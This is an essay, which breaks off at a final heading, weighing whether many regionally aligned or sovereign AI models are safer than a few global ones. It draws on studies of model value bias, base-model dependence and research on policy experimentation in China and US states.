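# Whether a world of many regionally aligned AI systems is safer than a few global ones

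## What regional and global AI systems are, and what "safer" means here

AI language models such as ChatGPT answer questions, write software and do office work for people in most countries. A global model is one that its developer offers in many countries with the same behavioural rules. A regional model is one that a company, government or university has trained or adapted to follow the language, law or values of one country or region. Alignment means making an AI system behave as its designers, users or a society intend, and regional alignment means making it behave as one particular society intends.

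Governments are paying for more and more regional AI, usually under the name "sovereign AI". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed projects outside the United States and China. Its *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. Gordon (2026) reports in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* that Europe mostly wants to keep personal data at home, the Middle East and much of Asia want a local industry, and smaller economies fear that a foreign supplier will cut them off. None of these motives is to prevent a worldwide catastrophe, so any effect the projects have on that risk is a side effect.

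### How a model gets its behaviour

Building a model starts with pretraining. The developer runs trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words) through a network of numbers called weights, and adjusts them slightly so that the network gets better at predicting the next token. Most of the model's knowledge and many of its assumptions come from this stage. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, SK Telecom and its partners pretrained A.X K1, a Korean model with 519 billion weights, on about 10 trillion tokens over 73 days, using up to 1,536 NVIDIA H200 chips.

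After pretraining, the network continues text fluently, but it does not reliably answer a question or refuse a dangerous one. Developers train it further to do both, first by showing it examples of good answers, then by having it write its own and rewarding the better ones. Someone has to decide which answers are better, and some companies write down their criteria. OpenAI trains its models to follow a public rulebook, the Model Spec, which covers behaviour across a wide range of situations. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, deals with risks from the most advanced capabilities.

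Whoever runs the finished model can add standing instructions and filters without changing its weights. A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks requests and answers and blocks some of them. AI Singapore, a national research programme, trained a filter named SEA-Guard to recognise toxicity, self-harm and other unsafe content in a Southeast Asian context, according to Thian's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse seriously harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that developers increasingly combine safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does less damage.

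Local adaptation means changing an existing model for one jurisdiction, a territory whose authorities can make binding rules, such as a country or the European Union. It can happen at any point after pretraining, and it is usually small compared with the training that came before. Alibaba trained its Qwen3-32B model on 36 trillion tokens. The Southeast Asian version was then trained on another 100 billion from the region, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). That is about one regional token for every 360 earlier ones. Token counts are a poor measure of influence, since a little further training can change a model's manner a lot. Still, the regional team had no say in most of that model's training.

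### Four arrangements

The ordinary version of ChatGPT is the clearest example of a single global model. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says the Model Spec's rules "apply everywhere our models are deployed". A few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the leading global models. Because there are so few suppliers, a rule aimed at some users can affect all of them. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic shut down all access to certain models because it could not reliably comply with a restriction on foreign nationals, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026).

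A global model with local adaptation keeps the same developer and underlying weights but changes some behaviour for one place. In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) offered partner countries a customised ChatGPT and help building data centres, aiming for ten projects in a first phase. By February 2026 it was piloting a version for students in Estonia that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods. OpenAI decides how far such changes may go. More broadly, customers of "sovereign" products from OpenAI, Microsoft and NVIDIA gain control over location and jurisdiction but not over the underlying technology, according to a Stanford report summarised in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026).

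Other countries start from open weights, which are model parameters that a developer has published for anyone to download, run and modify. The original model is called the base model, and adapted versions can inherit its flaws. For example, AI Singapore uses public money to develop SEA-LION, and a version from May 2026 is based on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, according to its documentation (AI Singapore, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, 2026). National institutes, universities and telecom companies do most of this work, usually because it costs a fraction of what pretraining does. They are not trying to match the leading laboratories. Singaporean minister Tan Kiat How said in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* (2025) that SEA-LION is not a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence).

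The fourth arrangement is a model that a country or bloc trains independently, from pretraining onwards. South Korea runs a government contest for such models, and its entry test defines "independent" strictly. In January 2026 the science ministry disqualified Naver Cloud because the company had not trained its model from newly initialised weights (The Korea Times, *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, 2026). By August, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage were the three teams left (The Asia Business Daily, *Ministry of Science and ICT Selects Upstage, SK Telecom, and LG AI*, 2026).

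India started more recently and is spending less. Its government provided $21 million of a $27 million funding round for Soket AI, a start-up of about 20 people. In December, Soket released the weights of Eka-1, a 26-billion-parameter model whose training focused on 22 Indian languages and about 20 others from developing countries. The final training run cost $2–3 million, according to the Korean technology reporter 김 (2026), in *인도도 독자 AI 키운다…세계 각국 기술 자립 속도전*. Eka-1 is one of 20 model projects the Indian government had selected for support by August. Germany is supporting a 100-billion-parameter model meant to reflect European values and regulation, and Switzerland released its own model, Apertus, in 2025.

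CNAS counted 21 projects to build models from scratch in June 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. All of their models lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Independent models are generally weak except for China's, as American and Chinese companies have developed virtually all of the top-ranked models. A weaker model can still be good enough for a small country. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model beat one of Meta's models at the task.

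Some products fit none of these categories well. Gordon notes that in September 2026 Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched an Arabic-language model built by the Chinese developer MiniMax.

### Models, bases and authorities

"Many AI systems" can mean many models, many independent base models underneath them, or many authorities that set their rules. People often switch between these counts, even though one can be high while the others are low.

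Suppose twenty countries download the same version of Qwen, train it further on local texts and release the results under national names. There are now twenty models and as many as twenty authorities setting their rules, but all the models share one base. A flaw that pretraining left in Qwen may be present in all twenty.

| Case | Models | Independent bases | Final say over the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
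| One company offers one model in twenty countries | 1 | 1 | 1 company, within local laws |
| The company adapts that model for each country | 20 versions | 1 | 1 company, within local laws |
| Twenty countries adapt one open-weight model | 20 | 1 | up to 20 |
| South Korea's three finalists | 3 | 3 | 3 companies under 1 government |

The real world is close to the third row. By CNAS's count, 14 of the 25 national model projects that disclose a base use Meta's Llama family. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, published in the newsletter consensusdrift by a co-author of the index, includes Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Indonesia's Sahabat-AI, Taiwan's TAIDE, Greece's Krikri and Chile's Latam-GPT among them. Llama has several versions, so these projects may not share identical weights, and a flaw in one version may be absent from the next. The true overlap could also be larger than these figures suggest.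 Of the about 63 model projects CNAS tracks, 25 have a known base and 21 were built from scratch, which leaves at least 17 or so whose foundations are not public.

A system's name also doesn't reliably show which model it was built on. SEA-LION has variants built on four different base models (Llama, Qwen, Apertus and Google's Gemma), so one regional brand can hide some diversity. Dependence can also run through several layers. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2* describes how Gemma 2 served as the base for a version of SEA-LION, and how Indonesian developers built Sahabat-AI on SEA-LION. A version of Sahabat-AI built on that Gemma-based model is a national system that depends on both a regional model and an American one.

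Even separate base models are only partly independent. Two teams that train models from scratch may still use many of the same web pages and the same training methods. They probably also use the same chips, since NVIDIA supplies 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index.

The number of base models could soon rise or fall, because the supply of good open weights is uncertain. Meta's AI chief has said that its Muse Spark model is not suitable for open release in its current form, according to consensusdrift. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not remote access through the developer's servers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Countries that lose their preferred base model might train their own.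 They might equally switch to the few that remain, in which case the world would have more regional models built on a less varied set of base models.

### Three grades of harm

A wrong tax bill and the end of humanity would both count as harm from AI, and an arrangement that prevents one may do nothing about the other. It helps to separate three grades:

- Local and recoverable harm stays mostly inside one jurisdiction, whose institutions can put things right. A health service's model might misread a regional dialect and give bad advice until officials withdraw it.
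- Worldwide but recoverable harm reaches many countries and leaves them able to rebuild. Attackers might use a flaw in a popular model to stop payments on several continents for weeks. A pandemic that killed millions could belong here too.
- Permanent loss leaves nobody able to repair the damage. Human extinction is the clearest case. Another is lock-in, where a state of affairs, such as a set of values or a regime, becomes extremely hard to reverse.

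"Recoverable" here means that a society can recover from the harm, even if some victims cannot, such as a patient who dies because of bad advice. The grades also combine how far a harm spreads with how long it lasts, which makes one kind of case hard to grade. If AI made a dictatorship in one country impossible to remove, the harm would be local but would belong with permanent loss, because the people living under it could not undo it.

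A step can be irreversible without causing a permanent loss. Releasing an open-weight model is such a step, because users can strip its safeguards with little effort and nobody can recall the weights, as the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* points out. Most releases will not end in disaster, but after each one the developer can no longer correct a problem by switching the model off, as the developer of a closed model can.

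A hypothetical example shows how an arrangement can be safer by one measure and less safe by another. Suppose there are twenty regions, and any given model has a 5 percent chance of failing badly in a year. If all twenty regions use one global model, there is a 5 percent chance that they all suffer together. If each region has its own model, and failures are independent and don't spread, the chance that at least one region suffers rises to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, while the chance that all twenty suffer in the same year falls to practically nothing (0.05²⁰). The average number of regions harmed is one per year either way. Most people would prefer frequent local failures to a rare worldwide one, since the other nineteen regions can help.

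The trade depends on the models failing independently and on harm staying within each region. If the twenty models share a base and the flaw lies in that base, they can fail together much as a single model would. If harm crosses borders, twenty models can be more dangerous than one. Suppose a bad failure means helping someone build and release a contagious pathogen. One failure anywhere could then harm everyone, and the yearly chance of a worldwide disaster is 64 percent with twenty independent models, against 5 percent with one. Assuming equal failure rates also simplifies the comparison. A regional developer may know local conditions better than a company in California does, or may have a much smaller safety team.

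If many authorities had capable models of their own, it would be harder for any one of them to impose its values on the whole world, but more developers would have the chance to build something that nobody could stop. Ranking the arrangements overall requires weighing these two kinds of permanent loss against each other and against more ordinary failures. Because a permanent loss can't be repaired, even a small change in its probability may matter more than a large change in the number of local accidents.

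## The argument that people's values differ too much for one global model

One case for regional models starts from the fact that people disagree about right and wrong. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, present it as a case about safety. Five of the six work at Google DeepMind, though they stress that the opinions are their own. Their reasoning has four steps:

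1. People go on disagreeing about morality even when they have time, information and freedom from pressure.
2. A single standard of behaviour for AI therefore imposes some group's values on everyone else.
3. People resent this, so they distrust the systems and resist them.
4. Distrust and resistance weaken the cooperation that the world needs to manage dangerous AI.

The first two steps could equally support a complaint about fairness. The safety claim depends on the last two, which have the least evidence.

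### Whether moral disagreement would ever end

Leibo and colleagues think that much alignment research assumes an "axiom of rational convergence". This is the idea that rational people with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and free of bias and coercion, would end up with the same correct beliefs and values. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace and still get a consistent geometry. They suggest that one can similarly drop convergence and build a theory of AI safety that treats disagreement as permanent. One of their examples of such disagreement is fairness, which can mean equal shares, help according to need, reward for effort or respect for rank.

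Leibo and colleagues mainly criticize coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Under his proposal, an AI would work out what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together, and act on it. They object that this treats today's disagreements as errors to filter out.

The criticism is partly unfair. A reader of the forum version of *Societal and technological progress* replied that being rational doesn't determine what a person values, so a rationalist has no reason to expect people to agree on values. Yudkowsky's proposal also has the AI act only where people's extrapolated wishes coincide, so it would do little if few of them did. Leibo told critics that he and his co-authors find it more helpful to start from different assumptions.

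Nobody can observe what people would believe under ideal conditions, so the research that Leibo and colleagues cite supports only the weaker claim that many disagreements persist despite education, information and time to think. That claim is enough for their argument, because developers have to decide this year how a model answers a question about divorce, even if everyone would agree after a thousand years of reflection.

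Proponents who extend this argument to facts, on the grounds that standards of evidence are as culturally contingent as any other norm, go further than they need to. This is risky in a safety argument because whether a virus spreads through the air doesn't depend on the country, and a model that repeated a local misconception about it could endanger neighbouring countries too. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue instead, in *Position*, that competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness should be a minimum standard everywhere, and that models' values should differ only once they meet it.

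### How much morality people share

The philosopher Michael Walzer distinguished thick from thin morality. Thick morality is a community's full code, including ideas of honour, piety and duty that make little sense outside the culture. Thin morality is the few general principles that hold across cultures, such as preventing harm. Leibo and colleagues doubt that anyone can write thin rules for AI without unintentionally including some of their own thick ones. They argue that members of a community can't tell which of their rules are thick and which are thin, because the community may punish a breach of an arbitrary rule just as it punishes a breach of a vital one.

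The case for one global model is strongest when it relies on a short list of shared prohibitions. People can agree on a prohibition while disagreeing about the reason for it. A Catholic and an atheist utilitarian may both refuse to help someone spread smallpox, even if they disagree about marriage, God and the proper size of the state.

Surveys give some support to the view that people in different countries share many values. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three data sets, which covered 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,359 people in 19 European countries and 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People widely agreed that values to do with autonomy, relationships and competence were very important. Only conformity values looked like a good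 marker of a distinct culture.

Some subjects also divide people much more than others. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) compares survey answers from social groups within Singapore. All the groups had the same most common answer on 10 of the 20 questions about security, 6 of the 23 about ethical values, and none of the 12 about religious values.

Agreement on broad values can be shallow, though. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses PRISM, a dataset of about 1,500 English speakers' preferences about AI answers. Everyone appeared to want truthfulness, but people had different ideas of what makes a statement true. They openly disagreed about guardrails. This disagreement may still be compatible with a shared core, because "guardrails" covers many kinds of restriction. Someone who is annoyed when a chatbot won't write a rude joke may be happy for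 it to withhold a recipe for nerve gas.

A longer list of values is harder to defend as common ground. Kazeev and Phan include lawfulness, but laws differ between countries. They acknowledge that some governments require models to endorse particular claims, which can make it impossible for a model to be both lawful and honest. A developer then has to obey the law or leave the market.

Leibo and colleagues' own design is closer to a shared core than their philosophy suggests. It has four principles:

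- Contextual grounding: a model should have information about where it is operating, who is using it and for what.
- Community customisation: communities should shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits that the wider society sets.
- Continual adaptation: a model should keep learning from people's approval and disapproval.
- Polycentric governance: many overlapping authorities, from individual users to regulators, should share the decisions.

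Their design can run on a single base model, whose provider, they write, "would maintain fundamental safety guardrails". Somebody at that company then has to decide which guardrails are fundamental. That means writing thin rules, which they thought nobody could do neutrally. The remaining dispute is over how long the common list should be and who writes it. The design also gives no particular support to countries that train models from scratch, since adapting a common base would be enough.

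### Whose values current models express

OpenAI's own researchers acknowledged in 2022 that nobody can train a system "aligned to everyone's preferences at once" (quoted in Peter and Devlin, 2025, *Decentralising LLM Alignment*). It is harder to establish which way a given model leans.

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures, in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supports. Then, in a fresh conversation, they asked the same model how favourable each description was. They didn't ask models for their opinions directly because the answers change with the wording. The results varied with the language and the region of the model's maker. Chinese models working in Chinese described Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders more favourably than American models working in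 English did, and described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists less favourably.

Models from companies in the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured figures with progressive views, while xAI's Grok was relatively favourable to supporters of national sovereignty. Alibaba's model was more internationally oriented than Baidu's. A country's models therefore don't share one set of values, even before anyone adapts them for a region. The models in this study date from 2024, and the researchers did not try to establish what caused the differences.

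Comparisons of models' answers with opinion surveys also show a Western leaning. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a test of five GPT models, whose answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. In the later versions, naming a country in the prompt brought the answers closer to those of its people for 71–81 percent of countries.

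Newer models show a similar pattern. For *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, on behalf of users from ten countries. Two other AI models scored the 840 answers from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers. The gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points more collectivist than the survey answers, because the models treated Japanese users as more collectivist than Japanese people say they are.

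These numbers are less reliable than they look. The study compares advice about arranged marriage with survey answers about a different question, divorce. The gap for Germany was 0.68, not far below India's 0.82. If the advice is "too individualist" for Germans as well, some of the average gap may come from the scoring, or from a tendency to tell everyone to follow their heart, rather than from a clash between Western and other values.

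Models that are better at a language don't reliably match its speakers' opinions better. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, asked six older models from Google and OpenAI to imagine the opinions of random people, in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, and compared the results with real surveys. For Google's Gemma models, better language skills went with a better match in all four languages. For OpenAI's models, this held only in English (a coefficient of 0.11), and the match got worse with better skills in Dutch (−0.19). In Dutch, five of the six models matched American opinion better than Dutch opinion. None of the six showed this American slant in Portuguese.

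All such results depend on how researchers ask the questions. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of options with no right answer. The models' ranking stayed much the same when the topic, role or language changed, but their scores moved by more than 20 percent of the scale. They also cite a study in which models' questionnaire answers had almost no correlation (0.04) with how the same models completed descriptions of situations. We can therefore be fairly confident that one model leans further than another on a given test, but much less confident about how far either is from the views of Nigerians.

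A model can lean clearly towards certain values without imposing them on everyone, because it can treat different users differently. All three models Jeripity Venkata tested gave more collectivist advice when the prompt included a line such as "I am from India" than they gave for an English prompt without one. A global developer could use this to let users choose how traditional their advice should be. The second step of the argument is therefore weak, because one global model can apply different standards to different users, although one company still decides how much variation to allow.

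### Whether a country is the right unit

Regional models reduce the mismatch only to the extent that people disagree along regional lines. Take two countries of equal size and a yes-or-no question, such as whether adult children should obey their parents about marriage. Suppose 80 percent say yes in one country and 20 percent in the other. A single model that takes either side suits half of all people, while two national models that follow the local majority suit 80 percent. If the split is instead 55 to 45 in one country and 45 to 55 in the other, two national models suit only 55 percent. Differences between the countries make up 36 percent of the total variance in answers in the first case and 1 percent in the second.

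*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) summarises a debate about how much people's values depend on their country. Fischer and Schwartz argue that values vary much more within countries than between them. Akaliyski and colleagues replied in 2021 that nations are powerful cultural units, with a stronger effect than demographic differences within a country or religions that span several. Both could be right, because nationality may predict someone's values better than age or income does and still leave most of the variation unexplained.

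Wightman and colleagues then put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial AI models and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. A person's country predicted how closely the models' answers matched theirs about as well as 15 personal characteristics combined, including education, income, occupation and religion. Using both country and characteristics gave much better predictions than using either alone. The models' answers were closer to those of richer and better-educated people, and of people in western Europe. National models might close the gap between countries, but gaps within a country, such as between a professor and a farm worker, would need separate attention.

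A model's origin was a poor predictor of how closely its answers matched those of Europeans. On a scale where 1 means identical answers, Claude Opus 4.7 was the closest to Europeans overall, at 0.745. Of three versions from the French company Mistral, one scored 0.71 and two scored 0.58, which is below the 0.61 of the Chinese company DeepSeek. These are general-purpose models, and one tuned to European opinion might do better.

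Aligning models by country works especially badly for people who reject their government's official values. A supporter of the democratic opposition in Hong Kong is one example. The city has about half a percent of China's population, so its opinions barely affect a national average, and the official line is even further from her views than that average is. Going by Buyl and colleagues' results, a Chinese model would probably describe the politicians she admires less favourably than an American one would. The foreign global model therefore fits her better than the regional one, which would impose values she rejects.

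How much this matters depends on what else she can use. A Chinese model adds to her options if foreign models stay available, but if the authorities block them, she is worse off than she would be with a single global model. A separate model for Hong Kong would suit her better, but her neighbour who supports Beijing would then have the same complaint. When a question affects only the person asking, the simplest remedy is to let that person choose, which doesn't require a regional model. Leibo and colleagues also count trade unions and religious groups as communities, and these can be much smaller than a country or spread across many.

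### From resentment to danger

Leibo and colleagues assert that badly fitting AI will erode trust and provoke a backlash, but they offer no measurements of either. The studies above don't either, because they compare AI answers with people's opinions and don't test whether people with a poor match trust AI less. Governments do worry about foreign values in AI, according to Didenko and colleagues. But the motives for sovereign AI that Gordon reported were mainly data, local industry and the fear of losing access, and all three would remain even if an American model followed local norms perfectly.

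Jeripity Venkata worries about nearly the opposite reaction, that people who keep asking a chatbot about their marriages and careers might gradually absorb its individualism. If so, people's values would become more alike without much resistance. That could be a serious loss, but it wouldn't cause the breakdown in cooperation that the safety argument predicts.

For the last step of the argument, Leibo and colleagues describe two obstacles to joint action against AI catastrophe. The first is getting started. People who agree on "preventing human extinction" may still disagree about which sacrifices are acceptable and who should make them, and some communities rank sacred values above survival. The second is free-riding, where each party benefits from the reduced risk but leaves the sacrifices to others. Differences in values plausibly make the first obstacle worse, and resentment of a foreign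 model could too. But countries with identical values would also be tempted to free-ride, and giving each its own model would not change that.

This argument is also in tension with its proponents' broader theory. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) describes a society as a group that stays stable through its ways of resolving conflicts, even though its members want different things. History offers some support for this, since the United States and the Soviet Union both backed the eradication of smallpox during the Cold War. If rivals can cooperate without sharing values, a moderate mismatch between a chatbot's values and its users' values shouldn't wreck their cooperation. The theory gives more reason to worry about domination, where one side feels it has no say in the rules.

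Most of the documented harm is therefore a matter of fairness, such as a Nigerian family getting advice that suits it badly or a student reading a slanted biography. In terms of the three grades of harm, this is usually local and recoverable. Peter and Devlin argue for decentralising alignment on grounds of fairness, because a few companies currently decide which views count as helpful or harmful. Their argument would hold even if AI posed no catastrophic risk.

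This argument supports regional systems on safety grounds only if people come to see common safeguards as foreign rule and reject the ones that prevent disasters along with the ones that merely offend them. A global developer that enforces a long list of contested rules on sex, religion and politics runs that risk. The argument is much weaker against a short list of prohibitions on things like building pathogens, and these prohibitions matter most for preventing a permanent loss.

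## Whether regions experiment and learn from one another

Nobody yet knows which rules for AI work best, and regions that adopt different rules could help everyone find out. Justice Louis Brandeis made this argument about US states in 1932, when the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to make and sell ice. He wrote in his dissent that a single state could "serve as a laboratory" and try new social and economic policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

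Brandeis was asking judges not to stop legislatures from trying things during the Depression. He wanted the national government to have the power to experiment too, so he wasn't claiming that states do it better. Later writers turned his remark into a general case for decentralisation, which works only if four things happen:

- Regions try different things.
- Someone measures the results in a way that allows a fair comparison.
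- Other regions adopt what worked.
- Failures stay local, and the region can undo them.

Brandeis had little reason to worry about failures spreading, because a state that handles ice licensing badly raises the price of its own ice. Economists have mostly asked whether regions would experiment at all.

### Why regions wait for one another

Suppose two similar regions both want a rule that keeps children safe on chatbots without cutting them off from homework help. Each can run a $9 million trial that has a one-in-three chance of finding a rule that works. A working rule is worth $36 million to each region, and either can copy the other's for free.

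A region on its own would run the trial, since it expects to gain $12 million and pays $9 million. With a neighbour, its expected gain depends on what the neighbour does:

| | Neighbour runs a trial | Neighbour waits |
|---|---|---|
| This region runs a trial | $11 million | $3 million |
| This region waits | $12 million | $0 |

If both regions run trials, the chance that at least one succeeds is 56 percent, which is worth $20 million to each region before costs. But once one region has committed to a trial, the other does slightly better by waiting, so the likely result is one trial instead of two. The chance of finding a working rule then falls to 33 percent, and the regions' combined gain after costs falls from $22 million to $15 million. They might also both wait for a while, each hoping the other will go first.

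A region that waits for its neighbour's trial is also free-riding. Callander and Harstad (2015), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, added that regions choose which policy to try as well as whether to try one. (The odds and the cost-to-benefit ratio above come from one of their examples.) A region can discourage its neighbour from waiting by testing a rule that would suit the neighbour badly. If using the other region's rule cost a region $9 million in poor fit, waiting would be worth $9 million, the same as running a trial, and both regions would be willing to run one.

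Two regions with somewhat different needs can therefore do better than two identical ones. In the example, they gain $18 million between them, compared with $15 million for identical regions. Similar regions can deliberately test rules their neighbour can't use, but each then has to test a rule it likes less than its favourite. Both would be better off if they agreed to test their favourites, but neither can enforce the agreement. If their needs differ too much, neither copies the other, and each does no better than it would alone.

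The disagreements about values described in the previous section therefore give a country more reason to run its own trials, but also make the results less useful to other countries.

### Imposing one rule after the trials

Callander and Harstad then added a central authority that lets regions experiment first and imposes a single rule on all of them later. They cite the European Union, which has introduced some successful local policies elsewhere as its powers have grown. In their basic model, imposing one rule after the experiments can only make things worse, because regions that wanted to copy a success would have done so anyway.

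Regional experiments can improve when regions expect a central authority to choose one region's rule for all of them. A region that doesn't experiment might have to adopt its neighbour's rule, even one that failed, so it has more reason to test its own. Regions may also choose rules that others could accept, in the hope that the authority picks theirs. Callander and Harstad call this a policy tournament.

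The tournament helps only if a trial is more likely to fail than to succeed. When both regions are likely to succeed, the authority will probably have to discard one of the successes, which makes running a trial less attractive. The regions also can't be too different. In the example above, harmonising beats leaving regions alone when a region would lose between about $2 million and $4.5 million by living with its neighbour's favourite rule (calculated from the working-paper version, Callander and Harstad 2013).

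The number of regions also matters. If each trial has a one-in-three chance of success, harmonising is worse once there are three or more regions, because another region will probably succeed and a region's own trial is less likely to matter. With sixty countries, harmonising could help only if each trial had less than a one-in-sixty chance. The calculation leaves out the savings from having one rule, such as a company needing to build only one product. Callander and Harstad show that large enough savings would make harmonising the better choice.

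In the model, paying for good ideas works better than imposing them. If a region that copied a rule had to pay the region that invented it $3 million, two identical regions would both be willing to run trials, and neither would have to accept a rule it disliked. Countries could do something similar for AI by contributing to a fund that pays for trials and for publishing the results.

### Central authorities can experiment too

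A single authority can try different policies in different places. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, note that national governments routinely run local trials. They cite a 2003 survey that counted well over 100 pilot schemes in the UK in the previous five years, and whose author thought the country might run out of places where nothing had yet been tested. A company with one global model can also run local trials, and OpenAI's student version of ChatGPT in Estonia is an example.

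Cai and Treisman compare three self-governing districts with the same three districts under one national government. For example, a failed trial might harm a district twice as much as a successful one benefits it in the same period. A district whose trial succeeds can repeat the policy in a second period, when the others can copy it.

If everyone's gains and losses count, at least one trial is worthwhile when the chance of success is a third or more. A self-governing district counts only its own gains and losses, so it won't try unless the chance is at least a half. A national politician needs to win only two of the three districts, so they may go ahead even when the chance is below a third. They can run the trial in the remaining district, so that voters in the other two get the benefit without the risk.

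Self-governing districts experiment too little, and a central government usually experiments too much. Districts also tend to duplicate each other's experiments, since each picks whichever looks most promising, while a central government can try a variety. These results assume that the central government is as well informed and competent as the districts. Cai and Treisman accept that better local knowledge could change the comparison.

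A global AI company could have a similar incentive, even though it doesn't face elections. If most of its revenue came from a few countries, it might test its riskier features in the others. That would be an argument for letting the countries where it tests veto trials, which they could do without having their own model.

### What happened in China and the United States

The theory is mostly about whether regions experiment. The best evidence suggests that measuring results and acting on them are at least as hard.

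China's central government often tests a policy in some places before deciding whether to extend it to the whole country, and it has done so on a scale that few countries can match. In a working paper, Wang and Yang (2021) used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 trials between 1980 and 2020. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2025) found that these trials gave an overly optimistic picture of the policies.

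In 80.7 percent of the trials, the chosen places were richer on average than those left out, compared with roughly half if selection had been random. Local politicians also tried unusually hard, since taking part in a successful trial improved their chances of promotion. Local governments spent about 5 percent more on the relevant policy area during a trial, but this extra spending didn't appear when the policy went national. The trials could therefore make a policy look more effective than it would be nationwide.

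Beijing could have corrected for this, but didn't fully do so. Trials were more likely to lead to a national policy if the test sites happened to get an unrelated windfall from land sales. About 54 percent of the trials became national policy, and when they did, places that resembled the test sites benefited more than the rest. China was therefore good at trying policies and spreading them, but much worse at judging which ones to spread.

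American states choose for themselves whether to copy each other, so they are closer to independent countries. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, traced 602 policies adopted from the 1950s to 2020. They estimated how well different kinds of similarity between states predicted that one would adopt a policy after another had. Until about 2000, the best predictor was geographic proximity, which could reflect learning, competition or shared needs among neighbours.

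By the 2010s the best predictor was which party controlled the state government. For states where one party held the governorship and both houses, the estimate for party control was 0.64, compared with 0.42 for geography and 0.20 for demographic and economic similarity. The scales are comparable, and a higher number means a better predictor. Differences in voters' opinions didn't explain the role of party control.

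The expansion of Medicaid, a US public health insurance programme, shows how partisanship can override need. The federal government paid the full cost for newly eligible people at first and 90 percent later. Even so, states adopted the expansion along party lines, and those that held out had a larger share of residents who would have benefited.

DellaVigna and Kim warn that most of their findings describe patterns and don't establish causes. They couldn't observe how well most of the policies worked. Among the smaller group that economists had evaluated, party mattered to the spread of effective and ineffective policies alike. States may still learn, mainly from others run by the same party, but this finding makes it hard to believe that good policies spread simply because they are good. Countries might likewise copy AI rules from their allies and ignore better results from a rival.

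A third study gives the most support to local control. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, examined Chinese policies of all kinds from 2004 to 2020 and found that roughly 80 percent of new ideas began with local governments. After 2013, Beijing began promoting officials for carrying out central policies rather than for inventing their own. Central industrial policies were 18–22 percent less suited to the places that adopted them. Some provinces with little wind, for example, got "ghost" wind farms.

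Centralisation did remove one obstacle to learning. Officials who competed for the same promotions had avoided copying each other, even when their cities were alike. In their earlier paper, Luo, Wang and Yang (2025) valued this benefit at 121 billion yuan of industrial output a year, against a loss of 580 billion from badly suited policies. The 2026 summary gives a loss of 400 billion. These are rough calculations, but in both versions the loss is more than four times the benefit.

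The result is good evidence that local officials know more about local industry. It is much weaker evidence about AI safety, because it measures output, exports and patents, and the calculation leaves out effects such as cross-border pollution. China's local governments also had a superior who rewarded them for experimenting, and a national government such as Indonesia's has none.

Countries have other reasons to vary their AI, so some variety will appear without any reward, but careful measurement probably won't. Wiseman and Owen, in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, argue that a real policy experiment needs good data, repetition, and a way to separate the policy's effect from other differences. They doubt that American states often provide these, and they give examples where the federal government did. In one, after huge dust storms stripped away farmland, the US Department of Agriculture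 built research stations in different regions to test ways to protect the soil, and varied its methods by region. Hundreds of scientific papers have since reported the results of conservation programmes that grew out of this work.

### Copying between AI jurisdictions so far

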